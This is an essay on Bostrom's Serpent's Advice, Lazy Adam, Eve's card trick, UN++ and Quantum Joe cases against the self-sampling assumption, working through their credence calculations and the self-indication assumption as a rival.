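# Bostrom's Adam and Eve, UN++ and Quantum Joe cases against the self-sampling assumption

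## The self-sampling assumption and the five cases

In the philosophy of probability, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random draw from a set of observers, meaning creatures able to reason about their own place in the world. Philosophers and cosmologists use such rules when their evidence depends on someone existing to collect it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named SSA and argued for it, but he also invented the cases that make it hardest to accept. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) presents five of them. In each, people who follow SSA become almost certain that a chance event will go their way, only because a vast number of new people would come into existence if it didn't.

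Your birth rank is your position in the order in which all observers, past and future, come to exist. Your reference class is the set of observers from which you treat yourself as drawn. For the five stories, Bostrom takes this class to be all observers. If N observers ever exist, SSA sets the probability of your having any particular birth rank at 1/N. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, calls the rule a methodological prescription about what credence (strength of belief on a scale from 0 to 1) a reasonable person should have. Using it doesn't require believing that a lottery of souls actually took place.

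The case for SSA starts with the Dungeon. A hundred prisoners sit in a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red, and each prisoner has to guess the colour of his own. Most people say blue, with 90% credence, and SSA gives the same answer. Bostrom (2002), in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, supports this answer with a betting argument. If all the prisoners bet on blue, 90% of them win, against about half if they toss coins. If they all hold the same credence, 90% is the only figure at which a bookmaker can't guarantee a profit from the group. The answer is the same whether the prisoners drew lots for their cells or have been in them since the universe began, as long as they have no other evidence about the colour.

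The number of prisoners in the Dungeon is the same whatever the truth about the colours, but in the Incubator the number of people depends on a coin toss. A mindless machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine stops. If it lands heads, the machine creates another 99 people, one in each of cells 2 to 100. You find yourself in a cell, and before you know its number you give heads a credence of 1/2. Then you step out and see that you are in cell 1. The probability of this was 1/100 if the coin landed heads and 1 if it landed tails, so by Bayes's theorem (the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence) your credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/101.

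Some shift of this sort is hard to avoid if you began without knowing your number. Any other number on the door would have proved heads, so a 1 must count at least slightly against heads. Reasoning the same way is more contestable when you always knew your position, as Adam and Eve always knew that they were the first two people. Bostrom's rule still covers them because it concerns the probability of occupying a position given what the world is like, and that probability is supposed to exist whether or not you were ever unsure of your position.

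SSA also has a scientific motive. In a big enough universe, random processes will somewhere produce a person who makes any given observation, including one who measures the cosmic background radiation at 3.1 kelvin instead of the 2.7 that astronomers find. If the only evidence were that *somebody* makes the observation, no measurement could distinguish between theories of such a universe. SSA makes this possible because, if a theory implies that only a tiny fraction of observers see 2.7, it gives you only a tiny chance of seeing it. Anyone who rejects SSA because of the five cases needs another way to test these theories.

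The Doomsday argument applies the Incubator's step to humanity, with the total number of humans in place of the coin. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom (2002) gives the example of someone who initially assigns a 5% probability to a total of 200 billion humans and 95% to 200 trillion. After taking into account that they are roughly the 60 billionth human, they become about 98% sure of the smaller total.

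### One formula for all five

In *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of his book, Bostrom traces the Doomsday argument and the five stories to a common source, which is that the competing hypotheses disagree about how many observers there will ever be. One formula can therefore cover all of them. Bostrom works through the calculation only for the first story. The formula, and every credence below for which he gives no figure, are calculated here from his set-ups.

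Say that k observers exist and you are one of them. An event you want has chance p. If it happens, nobody else will ever come into existence. If it fails, the total will rise to N. By SSA, your probability of being among the first k is 1 if the event happens, since there is nobody else to be, and k/N if it fails. Bayes's theorem then gives the event the weight p and its failure the weight (1 − p)k/N, and your credence in the event is its share of the total weight:

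p / (p + (1 − p)k/N)

It is easier to see what is going on in terms of odds. The ordinary odds on the event are p to 1 − p, and SSA multiplies them by N/k. The multiplier has no upper limit. However unlikely the event, a large enough crowd waiting on the other branch will outweigh its unlikelihood. (As a check, the Incubator with k = 1, N = 100 and p = 1/2 for tails gives 100/101, as it should.)

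### The stories and their numbers

In **Serpent's Advice**, Adam and Eve know that if Eve conceives, they will have to leave Eden and will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them to have sex anyway, because it would be extremely improbable for them to be the first two of billions of people, but unsurprising for them to be in their position if they are the only people who ever exist. With k = 2, N = 2 billion and p = 1/2 for "no pregnancy", the risk of pregnancy is about one in a billion. This is the only calculation that Bostrom sets out in full in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*. Even when he lets Eve know all of medicine and gives her extensive statistics on conception from human drones too damaged to count as observers, she still seems to have foreknowledge of how a roughly even chance will turn out.

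John Leslie, a philosopher who defends the Doomsday argument, thinks Eve should still worry. In his view, the reasoning works without difficulty only when the relevant part of the future is already almost settled, which isn't so in the real world. Bostrom doubts that determinism matters here, but he adds that even if it does, we can ask what SSA implies for an Eve who knows that her world is deterministic. That reply seems enough to answer Leslie's objection.

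In **Lazy Adam**, the couple make a plan instead of relying on the serpent's reassurance. They now have a foolproof way of producing a child, and Adam is tired of hunting, so they form the firm intention to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Bostrom suggests a chance of 1 in 10,000 for the deer on a given morning and leaves the rest of the calculation to the reader. If having a child would lead to two billion people, the odds become about 100,000 to 1 in favour of the deer. Eve only had to predict an event, whereas Adam chooses it, so it seems to him that his intention can make the deer appear. Bostrom denies that any such power follows, but he accepts that Adam, reasoning by SSA, should expect the deer.

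Adam needs far more potential descendants if he wants to use the trick repeatedly. Suppose he plans several mornings in advance and will have the child the first time a deer fails to appear. With two billion descendants, the odds of a deer on both mornings of a two-morning plan are still about 10 to 1 in his favour. For three mornings they are about 1,000 to 1 against, and his credence in even the *first* deer drops to roughly one in a thousand. This is because someone committed to three such gambles is almost bound to end up with billions of descendants, so his early birth rank is little evidence of which morning the deer will fail to appear. Bostrom makes the same general point and estimates that Adam needs about 10⁴⁰ descendants for ten mornings, which agrees with the formula to within a factor of two. His figure for two mornings, at least ten million, looks too low, because even odds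 require about 200 million.

**Eve's card trick** moves the event into the past. Adam shuffles a deck in the morning. Later Eve, who has had no contact with the deck, decides she wants the queen of spades to have been on top, and the couple resolve to have a child unless it was. Here p = 1/52, and with the same two billion the odds in favor of the queen are about 20 million to 1. Any influence of Eve's resolution on the card would have to run backwards in time. Leslie's reservation about open futures also applies less strongly here, since the order of the deck is settled before Eve thinks of the plan.

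Toby Pereira extends this to mathematics in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020). In this variant, the couple know pi to two decimal places, have just found a way to work out five, and resolve to have a child unless the fifth is a 7. If they start with a credence of 1/10 that it is a 7, SSA makes them more than 100 million to 1 confident of it. The fifth decimal is 9. Pereira thinks this is worse than the deer or the card because the couple are now trying to force a mathematical truth. That may be right, but p in the card trick already measured ignorance about a settled fact, and the pi case differs mainly in that the hoped-for answer was never possible.

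Bostrom uses **UN++** to answer the objection that nobody will ever be in Adam's position. In the year 2100, an all-powerful, perfectly stable world government called UN++ learns of n possible gamma-ray bursts that threaten human settlements, each with a 90% chance of happening. It resolves that for each burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who will ever have lived by m. Such a government would be very hard to set up, but doing so wouldn't require anything supernatural.

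This calculation needs one extra step, because the plan can fail to different degrees. Let k be everyone who would ever live if no burst came. If j bursts happen, the total is k times m to the power j, and SSA divides the weight of that outcome by the same factor. Taking the bursts as independent, each can then be treated separately: a burst that fizzles keeps its weight of 0.1, and one that happens has weight 0.9/m. The credence that any given burst fizzles is therefore 1/(1 + 9/m), and the credence that all of them do is

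(1 + 9/m)⁻ⁿ

The ordinary chance that none of ten bursts occurs is one in ten billion. Under SSA it is about 91% if m = 1,000, and about 99% if m = 10,000. Bostrom says only that m must be sufficiently great compared to n; by the formula, it has to be many times 9n. But if all ten bursts occurred and m were 1,000, the government would have to bring the human total to 10³⁰ times what it would otherwise have been. Bostrom concedes that a plan covering many bursts may not be feasible, but sets this worry aside to consider the objection to SSA in its strongest form.

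**Quantum Joe** uses much smaller numbers. Joe, an amateur scientist, has found that he is alone in the cosmos so far. He builds a quantum device that outputs a digit from 0 to 9, all equally likely, and connects it to a machine. If the digit is zero, the machine is destroyed, and Joe lacks the materials to reproduce any other way. Otherwise, the machine makes ten thousand clones of him. With k = 1, N = 10,001 and p = 1/10, his credence in a zero is about 99.9%.

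Joe knows from the physics that the chance of a zero is one in ten. Under David Lewis's Principal Principle, credence should match a known objective chance unless you have inadmissible information, which is roughly information about the outcome that doesn't come by way of its chance. Eve could in principle be wrong about human fertility, and Adam about deer, but Joe knows the chance. His case therefore brings SSA into direct, or at least apparent, conflict with Lewis's principle, the most widely used rule connecting belief and chance.

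### What the calculations take for granted

All these numbers depend on Bostrom's stipulation that the people in each story, together with whoever they create, are the only observers that exist. If God put Adam and Eve in Eden, God doesn't count as an observer. Suppose two trillion observers live on other planets, all in Adam's reference class. Adam is then a tiny fraction of the class whether or not he has two billion descendants, so SSA improves the odds on his deer by only about a tenth of one per cent, and he would still need to hunt. Joe's story also requires that many-worlds interpretations of quantum mechanics be false. If every digit came up in some branch of reality, clones would exist whatever Joe saw.

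The new people must also belong to the reasoner's reference class. If they don't, N equals k in the formula, and the credence falls back to p. Nobody thinks rocks belong. If an incubator made a rock on heads instead of a second person, its one observer would have no reason to favour tails. It is less clear whether people who don't exist yet belong. Bostrom argues for counting them with an example from Leslie, in which three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand receive them in a later one. Someone who has an emerald and doesn't know which century it is should bet on the later one, even though the five thousand are not yet alive if it is in fact the earlier. This is persuasive as far as it goes, but Adam, unlike Leslie's emerald-holder, knows the date.

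Bostrom also assumes that the self-indication assumption is false. Under this rival principle, your existence is evidence for larger populations, which leads to different answers in all five cases.

The remaining stipulation is that Adam must be sure that he and Eve would keep to their plan and that a child would lead to billions of people. This is more demanding than it looks. The table shows how the credences change if there is a 1% chance that nobody else would come into existence after all. The last column is calculated from Bostrom's set-ups, as are the other SSA figures except the one for Serpent's Advice.

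| Case | Wanted event | Ordinary chance | Credence under SSA | Credence under SSA with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serpent's Advice | no pregnancy | 50% | all but one in a billion | 99% |
| Lazy Adam | a wounded deer | 0.01% | 99.999% | 1% |
| Eve's card trick | queen of spades on top | 1.9% | 99.99999% | 66% |
| UN++ (ten bursts, m = 10,000) | no bursts | 1 in 10 billion | 99% | 1 in 100 million |
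| Quantum Joe | a zero | 10% | 99.9% | 92% |

Even slight doubt about whether the plan will work undermines the Lazy Adam case, because a failed plan is a much more likely explanation of his early birth rank than a deer turning up. UN++ is more vulnerable. With ten bursts, the doubt has to stay below about one in ten billion before avoiding them all becomes more likely than the plan failing. Doubt has little effect on Quantum Joe's case, which requires only one ordinary piece of luck. His is probably the case to consider when someone objects that the stories require impossible knowledge.

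Bostrom raises that objection himself, asking how Adam could be sure that a message from God was authentic or that he wasn't dreaming. The astronomer Milan Ćirković had suggested that gaps like these make the results less troubling. Bostrom suspects that realistic numbers would only make the strangeness harder to see, and the table supports this. With 1% doubt, Adam should no longer expect his deer, but merely making a resolution about children still raises his credence in it to a hundred times the ordinary chance.

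## Whether the cases imply paranormal powers

Adam seems able to summon deer, and Eve seems able to choose the result of a card shuffle that has already happened. Bostrom agrees that if SSA really implied such powers, that would count heavily against it. He also grants his critics that a long enough run of deer, on exactly the mornings when Adam makes his plan, would show that Adam has paranormal powers. But he argues that no such run would occur. SSA gives Adam a reason to expect the deer, but that doesn't mean they would come.

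### Adam's mistake

A spectator outside Adam's reference class could know everything Adam knows except for indexical information, which is information about who, where or when you are. The spectator knows that Adam is one of the first two people but can't think "I am one of the first two people". Given the plan, the spectator's credence that a deer will appear is still the ordinary 1 in 10,000. Adam and the spectator both reason properly from the information they have, but at least one of them will be wrong.

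The disagreement is peculiar because nothing Adam could say would change the spectator's mind. They would agree if the spectator had picked a person at random from all of history and got Adam. Picking Adam would be far less likely if history contained two billion people than if it contained only two. Under SSA, Adam reasons as though he had been picked this way.

So far the story doesn't settle who is right, since there are possible worlds with the deer and possible worlds without. Bostrom therefore supposes that Adam and Eve really lived, that we came after them, and that they never tried the scheme, and he asks what would have happened if they had. He uses a simplified version of David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, in which the answer depends on what happens in the possible world where Adam makes his plan and which otherwise most resembles ours, both in its laws and in its history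 up to that moment. In that world the deer near the cave can be exactly where they really were, and in reality none of them wandered past. For deer to turn up on all the right mornings, they would have had to start from somewhere else. A run long enough to suggest a causal link would also need laws of nature that permit such links, and as far as we know ours don't. So if Adam had tried the scheme, the deer would not have come.

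The argument here depends mostly on the laws, which matter only for long runs. Bostrom admits that the difference in history is slight, but a single deer appearing one morning would be weak evidence of psychokinesis anyway.

Adam can follow every step of this reasoning, but he lacks the premise that many people were born after him. If he knew about us, his credence that a deer will come would have to drop to zero, because we exist only if he has a child, and once he has made the plan he has a child only if no deer comes. In fact, he knows at most that later people, if there are any, will know more than he does and will be sure that the plan failed. That gives him no reason to adopt their opinion. Since having a child would lead to two billion descendants, SSA makes him 99.999% sure that these people will never be born.

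Adam still seems to have something like a power, because his credence that a deer will appear rises sharply when he learns only that he has made his plan. Bostrom compares the plan to a barometer. A falling barometer is good evidence of rain but doesn't cause it, and Adam's plan could likewise be evidence that a deer will appear without causing it to.

The comparison is right that one event can be evidence for another without causing it, but it makes Adam's case look more ordinary than it is. The barometer reading and the rain have a common cause in the air pressure, so you learn nothing about the weather if you push the needle down by hand. Nothing in the forest that morning connects Adam's plan with the deer. He can make his plan on a whim, about any event he likes, and under SSA it still counts as evidence.

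In a later variant, Save the Puppy, you can't rely on hindsight. You are the only person in existence. A boulder is rolling towards a puppy that you can't reach, and beside you is a button that would create a trillion people. You firmly resolve to press it unless the boulder swerves. If the ordinary chance of a swerve is one in a million, SSA turns this into odds of about a million to one in favour. A later historian might know better, but you have to form an expectation now, and by SSA you should expect the resolution to work. If you choose your actions by what you would expect after taking them, you should also be willing to pay nearly as much for the button as you would for the puppy's life. The case would be different if a reliable predictor had foreseen your resolution and put a force field around the puppy, because the resolution would then be evidence of something in the world.

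### Ten thousand couples

Bostrom doesn't think Adam's being misled counts against SSA. Any rule of probability misleads some of the people who use it, like the ten prisoners in the red cells of the Dungeon, and the first two humans are in about as unusual a position as anyone could be. Judging the rule requires looking at how it does in normal cases too.

Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, replies that this misses the objection. If a theory implied that anyone who feels lucky should be 90% confident that a coin will land heads, it would be wrong even if the coin landed heads, because 90% is the wrong credence. Adelstein thinks Adam's confidence that a deer will limp past the cave is likewise wrong, whether or not one does.

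Suppose 10,000 first couples try Lazy Adam's plan. About one of them sees a deer. The other 9,999 were just as certain that a deer would appear, but they have a child instead. SSA therefore seems to be right for only one couple in ten thousand, whereas in the Dungeon it is right for ninety prisoners out of a hundred.

But a defender of SSA can rightly reply that if all these couples exist, about 20 trillion people will exist too, and whether one particular couple gets its deer changes this total by only one part in 10,000. SSA then gives each couple a credence of almost exactly 1 in 10,000, which matches the count. Bostrom makes a similar point about the Doomsday argument, which he thinks fails on its own terms if there are many extraterrestrial civilisations. The strange credence arises only when a couple is alone. If the 10,000 couples are only 10,000 ways things might have gone, then at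 most one of them is real and there is no group whose record we could check.

That defends SSA against the count, but it also weakens the case for SSA. The betting argument for SSA concerned prisoners who all exist and most of whom win their bets. Adam and Eve don't belong to any such group, so SSA's success in the Dungeon is weak evidence that it gives the right answer for them. Bostrom nearly says this when he calls their situation more complicated than the Dungeon, partly because the competing hypotheses imply different numbers of people. He thinks the case is no easier to settle in this respect than the Doomsday argument.

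### Could UN++ stop the bursts?

Hindsight doesn't help with UN++ either, because people might one day set up such a government. Bostrom considers a critic who argues that if we create UN++ and have it adopt the plan, then by SSA we have strong reason to think the bursts won't happen. The critic adds that we also have strong reason to think we *can* do both, so we have strong reason to think we can stop gamma-ray bursts, which is absurd.

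Bostrom accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. The first premise is about what we should expect on learning that we had adopted the plan. But we would have the power to stop the bursts only if, even supposing that we never adopt the plan, they would have failed if we had. Bostrom thinks this is false, because if we don't adopt the plan, the bursts almost certainly won't all fail, and adopting it would have made no difference. The high credence in the first premise depends on our birth rank, and he sees no reason why facts about who is doing the thinking should determine what would have happened in distant stars.

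This is convincing as long as nobody adopts the plan. Once UN++ exists and is certain to carry it out, Bostrom concedes that SSA would give us reason to expect the coincidences. He adds in a note that a large enough shift would overturn any confidence in current physics short of certainty. SSA can therefore make it rational to believe that you have paranormal powers, even though it doesn't give you any. The formula shows how quickly this happens. Suppose UN++ starts with a credence of one in a billion that its population policy can stop gamma-ray bursts, and adopts the plan for ten bursts with m = 10,000. The chance that luck alone would stop all ten is one in ten billion, so UN++ should become about ten to one confident that it has the power.

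Bostrom answers that we will almost certainly never be in this position. If UN++ carries out the plan, either a series of unlikely coincidences occurs or we are among the very first of an astronomical number of people. By SSA both are extremely improbable, so UN++ is extremely unlikely to carry out the plan. A calculation supports this, provided that the human total without the plan would be no larger than the total with the plan and no bursts. Someone who shares that one-in-a-billion credence in the power, and would otherwise give even odds on UN++ adopting the ten-burst plan, should, after taking account of their birth rank, put the probability of adoption at about one in a billion. In a note to *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, Ćirković similarly suggests that SSA may itself imply some kind of doomsday that prevents a UN++ from ever forming.

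Adelstein isn't satisfied with this. We can ask what people should believe in a situation even if it will never arise. It is also strange that your expectations about what you will do should depend on how many people would exist afterwards. Adelstein's most effective objection is a case in which somebody builds a nuclear device that will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47, and the world is otherwise safe. If survival would mean a thousand times as many people in total, SSA implies a credence of about 95% that the number will be 47. Here SSA doesn't make the set-up itself improbable. A world without the device would certainly have a huge population, so an early birth rank is evidence for the device, by a factor of about 21. The claim that such situations won't arise therefore doesn't hold in general. It holds for UN++ because the plan can only add people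 to a future that would otherwise have fewer.

Whether UN++ should adopt the plan is a separate question. Bostrom doubts that the answer can count for or against SSA, since supporters will call whatever SSA recommends rational and critics will disagree. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how well you would expect things to go if you learned that you had taken them, so it favours the plan if the bursts would be bad enough. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, so it recommends against the plan if adopting it wouldn't prevent the bursts.

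The case is less clear if a long run of failed bursts would itself count as paranormal causation. UN++ then has to choose without knowing whether it has the power, and its best evidence is the choice it is about to make. If it expects to adopt the plan, it should think it has the power and therefore adopt the plan, but if it expects not to, it should think it lacks the power and reject the plan. Bostrom calls this a "somewhat degenerate decision problem", in which UN++ should do whatever it first guesses it will do.

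Ćirković is less troubled by backward causation. He thinks it leads to paradox only if somebody can "bilk" it by letting the earlier event happen and then preventing the later event that caused it, as when a time traveller kills his own ancestor. He sees no way of doing this in the SSA cases, and Eve's card trick suggests why. If Eve peeks and sees a seven, then resolves to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top, she will have a child and the card will still be a seven. Her apparent power lasts only as long as she doesn't know the card. This protects SSA from contradiction, but Adelstein's complaint was that its credences are unreasonable, and unreasonable credences can still be consistent.

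Ćirković also answers the physicist Ken Olum, who objected that the chance of an asteroid strike shouldn't depend on what the strike would do to humanity. Ćirković thinks this confuses objective chance with credence. We don't understand everything that leads to an impact, so the probability we give it partly reflects our ignorance. That may be a fair reply about asteroids, but Joe knows exactly what the chance is in his case.

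### Joe's inadmissible information

The version of the Principal Principle that Bostrom applies to Joe is

P(B | HT) = Ch(B | T)

Here B is an event, H is the complete history of the world up to the present, T is the complete theory of the world's chances, P is rational credence and Ch is objective chance. (An earlier version of the principle led to contradictions when a future had some chance of happening but would make the theory of chance false if it happened.) Joe knows both H and T, so the principle seems to require his credence to be 1/10 and to rule out SSA's 99.9%.

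Bostrom replies that the principle doesn't apply, because Joe has inadmissible information. Chances summarise patterns among objective facts, and the fact that *I* am the first person isn't one of them. If you have relevant information that the chances leave out, your credence may have to differ from them. So Joe can consistently believe that a zero has a 10% chance of coming up and that it almost certainly will.

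But everyone has indexical information. You know roughly who you are and when you are living, and you still assign probability 1/2 to a fair coin landing heads. Bostrom says that indexical information is normally irrelevant to such questions and becomes relevant in special cases like Joe's. But it is relevant in Joe's case because of SSA. Unless you already accept SSA, the fact that Joe is first is no evidence about what his device will do. So the appeal to inadmissible information can show that SSA is compatible with the Principal Principle, but it gives no independent support for the 99.9% credence.

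Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, takes almost the opposite view. In his version of the principle, your credence must match the chances when your evidence is fully self-locating, meaning that it picks out at most one person and one time in each possible world. Your credence may depart from the chances when you don't know your position. Thomas argues that the principle must work this way to cover ordinary coin tosses, since people who toss coins know who and when they are, and a principle that applied only to people without this knowledge would be nearly useless.

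Joe meets Thomas's condition. He knows that he is the only person so far and that the device hasn't run, so his credence in a zero should be 1/10. An awkward consequence is that before Joe learned his place in history, he should have been about 90,000 to 1 confident that the clones would exist. Thomas accepts a similar result for the Doomsday argument, arguing that we have little idea what somebody without any self-locating information should believe. Joe's earlier confidence in the clones seems easier to accept than near-certainty about the next output of a device that he understands completely.

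Lewis took a position similar to Bostrom's on the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, Beauty wakes on Monday and, if a coin lands tails, wakes again on Tuesday with no memory of the first waking. Lewis held that when Beauty learns that it is Monday, she acquires inadmissible evidence about the coin. Thomas finds this hard to justify independently, or to fit into any systematic account of what makes evidence admissible.

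Leslie's objection about open futures is stronger against Quantum Joe than against Adam and Eve. Bostrom can't easily suppose that Joe's world is deterministic, since the story depends on a real chance (although Thomas allows for chances even in deterministic worlds). Someone who shares Leslie's view could therefore keep SSA for settled matters and say that Joe should base his credences on the physical chances.

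But it isn't obvious why openness should matter. On the view of time that Ćirković favours, there is no objective difference between past and future observers, and Joe's clones either are or aren't part of history. An event can be undetermined and still be a definite part of the future. *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, an essay on an internet forum, objects more bluntly that you can't treat yourself as typical of everyone who will ever live without some kind of precognition. This argument against SSA seems hasty, because Joe can be ignorant of how many people there will be and still have a probability of being first *given* each possible total, which is all he needs and which SSA supplies.

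Bostrom calls his results only "partially reassuring". He still finds it deeply counterintuitive that Eve needn't worry about pregnancy, that Adam should expect his deer to appear, and that Joe should second-guess quantum physics, and he considers this reason enough to look for a more general theory. He admits that he has no further argument to compel someone who accepts these conclusions to give up SSA.

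## How the self-indication assumption restores the ordinary chances

In a note to his 2001 paper, Bostrom concedes that combining SSA with the self-indication assumption (SIA) removes every strange result, including Adam's expectation that a deer will appear. Under SIA, your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number, so a world with twice as many observers gets twice the weight. Within each world, you still reason as though you were a random draw from its observers. Dennis Dieks first used SIA against the Doomsday argument in 1992. Bostrom rejects SIA because he thinks its consequences are just as bad.

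### The cancellation

In the Incubator, SIA makes you 100/101 confident of heads before you see your cell number, because heads would create a hundred people and tails only one. Learning that you are in cell 1 then lowers your confidence in heads to 1/2.

The same thing happens with any event of chance p that leaves the total at k people if it happens and raises it to N if it fails. SIA gives the two outcomes the weights pk and (1 − p)N. Finding that you are among the first k then multiplies the second weight by k/N, as it does under SSA, so the weights become

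pk and (1 − p)N × k/N = (1 − p)k

N has dropped out. Since k appears in both weights, your credence in the event is simply p.

| Case | Wanted event | Odds against it under SIA, before you know your place | Credence once you know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serpent's Advice | no pregnancy | a billion to 1 | 1/2 |
| Lazy Adam | a wounded deer | about 10 trillion to 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Quantum Joe | a zero | about 90,000 to 1 | 1/10 |

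Adam and Eve never actually hold the enormous odds, which are only an intermediate step in the calculation, because they have always known that they came first. The factors also cancel in UN++. Each burst would multiply the population by m, so the self-indication assumption multiplies the odds of the burst by m, and an early birth rank divides them by m. Each burst's probability therefore stays at 90%.

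The weighting has to be exactly proportional to the population. If it rose only with the square root of the population, the odds would still be about 3 to 1 in favor of Adam's deer appearing.

SIA doesn't restore the ordinary chance in every case. The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, shows that when you combine SSA with SIA, the choice of reference class stops mattering, provided the class includes everyone who could have had your evidence. You then weight each hypothesis by its ordinary probability multiplied by the number of people who would be in your evidential position if it were true. You get the ordinary chance back only if that number is the same whichever way the event goes.

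Adam meets this condition because none of his two billion descendants could think they were the first man, waiting in a cave to see whether a deer appears. He now agrees with the spectator who knows everything except who he is. Joe meets it too, but only because his clones would know that they were clones. If they woke in copies of his laboratory with his memories and couldn't tell whether the device had run, 10,001 people would be in Joe's position after any digit other than zero, but only one person would be after a zero. His credence in a zero would then be about 1 in 90,000.

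### Is SIA more than a patch?

In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, Adelstein argues that only SIA can avoid these unwanted results, even though it may seem to be just a device for getting rid of them. His most extreme case is a machine that guarantees a future with more than Graham's number of observers unless the next 100 hands in a poker game are all royal flushes. For five-card hands, the chance of 100 royal flushes in a row is about 1 in 10⁵⁸¹. But Graham's number is so large that your chance of being among the first 110 billion people in a future with that many observers would be far smaller, so without SIA you should expect the royal flushes.

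To show that this isn't peculiar to SSA, Adelstein imagines an Adam who is alone and doesn't know who he is or when he lives. He thinks the first human is equally likely to have no descendants or enough to bring the total number of humans to 10 billion. Then a voice tells him that he is the first human. This was certain on the first hypothesis and had a probability of one in 10 billion on the second, so he becomes almost sure that he will have no descendants. If God now promises him a wife and billions of offspring unless 20 coins all land heads, he should expect 20 heads, at odds of about 9,500 to 1. Something has to offset the effect of learning that he is first, and Adelstein argues that only a prior preference for the larger population could.

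This is a good argument against anyone who accepts that the ignorant Adam can count the unborn among the people he might be. Adelstein finds it parochial to exclude them, but a critic who does exclude them can reject the argument at that step.

Ken Olum gives a more direct reason to accept SIA in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2002). In his example, God tosses a coin and creates ten people on heads or a thousand on tails, each in a numbered room. If God had created both groups, everyone would agree that, before looking at your number, you should think you are probably in the larger one. Olum thinks you should reason the same way about two *possible* groups, only one of which God creates.

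He compares two experiments with subjects from a large pool. In the first, the experimenter tosses the coin and picks subjects at random, ten on heads or a thousand on tails. If you are picked, you should be 99% confident of tails, and if you then learn that your room is one of the first ten, you should return to 1/2. In the second, she has guaranteed you a place however the coin lands. Being picked is then no evidence about the coin, and a low room number makes you 99% confident of heads, which is the answer you get under SSA. For God's coin toss to resemble the second experiment, God must have been bound to create *you* in particular. At most nine other people could have had the same guarantee, so most of the thousand would be wrong to reason as you do. SSA also makes your credence jump oddly. Suppose God creates ten billion people on tails and some smaller number on heads. Under SSA your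 credence in heads is 1/2 even if the smaller number is one, but it drops to zero if that number is zero. Under SIA your credence falls smoothly towards zero as the number shrinks.

Olum then changes the experiment to resemble Lazy Adam. The experimenter fills ten rooms, the tenth subject tosses a coin and calls it, and she fills the other 990 rooms only if the call is wrong. For SSA's answer to be right, you must have had an equal chance of being in any of the thousand rooms if the call is wrong. But she has to decide before the toss whether to put you in one of the first ten rooms. She could arrange the equal chance only if she knew in advance how the call would turn out, and then your low room number would be evidence about the toss only because it revealed what she knew.

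 That, at least, is what someone sitting in one of the first ten rooms ought to think.

Bostrom can answer that SSA doesn't depend on any physical selection of observers, so it doesn't matter whether an experimenter could carry one out. That is fair, but he still has no reason to think of existence as guaranteed rather than lucky. Adelstein gives the example of a googolplex of eggs, of which either all or only a few million hatch into people. Someone who hatches seems right to infer that all the eggs probably hatched. If unhatched people could think for a few seconds inside their eggs, this inference would be beyond dispute, and Adelstein doesn't see why those few seconds should matter. A critic will say they matter a great deal, because they make each person someone who already existed and might have failed to hatch. Under SIA, you reason as if you were such a person even though you didn't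 exist beforehand.

The choice between Olum's two experiments may have no uniquely rational answer. Emily Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that there is never a rationally compelling way to assign credences that are purely about which observer you are. If she is right, SIA and SSA are both optional.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment about two theories of physics, T1 and T2. Both describe a finite universe, with 10²⁴ observers in T1 and 10³⁶ in T2, and the evidence so far favours neither. Physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes T2 a trillion times more likely than T1.

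In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003), Bostrom and Ćirković call this "something close to a reductio". Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories start out equally probable, but suggests that perhaps they shouldn't. If a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you will probably refuse. You will also refuse if he offers ten million, so your trust in him must shrink at least as fast as his promises grow. Perhaps a theory's prior probability should likewise fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes.

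Bostrom and Ćirković reply that simplicity in science means making few assumptions, and that cosmologists show no reluctance to believe in enormous universes. They also change the story so that both theories give the universe the same size, but one has a trillion times the density of observers, so a penalty on size can't favor either theory. The philosopher bets on the theory with more observers and loses when an experiment goes against it. Because the experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of misleading everyone, he is still a million to one confident in that theory, and he bets on it again.

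Olum could penalise theories for their number of observers. But this penalty exactly cancels SIA, and if he applied it to Adam's possible futures, Adam would again expect his deer to appear. He might apply it only to rival theories and leave chance events within a theory alone. Joe, who is certain of his physics, would then keep his 10% estimate, but learning your birth rank would once more favour theories with small populations, so the Doomsday argument would return for rival theories.

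Neal thinks the philosopher is right about the second story. Suppose a dozen observers live in the atmosphere of every star, and both theories agree about them. When the observers in our sun discover life on Earth, they will take it as strong evidence for the theory in which planets with life are common. We have the same information as they do, so it would be strange for us to disagree with them. People who use SSA can also reach agreement, but only if the star-dwellers start by favouring the theory with fewer planet-dwellers because it makes their own position less unusual. This is the same reasoning as the Doomsday argument. Neal finds no similar support for the philosopher when the theories differ in the size of the universe, although he doubts that anyone knows how to assign prior probabilities to such theories.

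SIA's defenders also reply that SSA is just as presumptuous once people know where they are. In one case, Earth is at the centre of a finite sphere of space, and observers elsewhere can tell that they aren't at the centre. T2 describes a bigger sphere than T1, with a trillion times as many observers. Both theories put the same number of people in your position, so under SIA you wait for the experiment, whereas under SSA you tell the physicists that T1 is a trillion times more likely. Adelstein has a similar case in which archaeologists find good evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans, and a philosopher tells them that their data must be wrong because we would be unlikely to have been born so late.

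So you can't avoid presumption by choosing SSA. But I don't think the two kinds of presumption are equally bad, and a coin example shows the difference most clearly.

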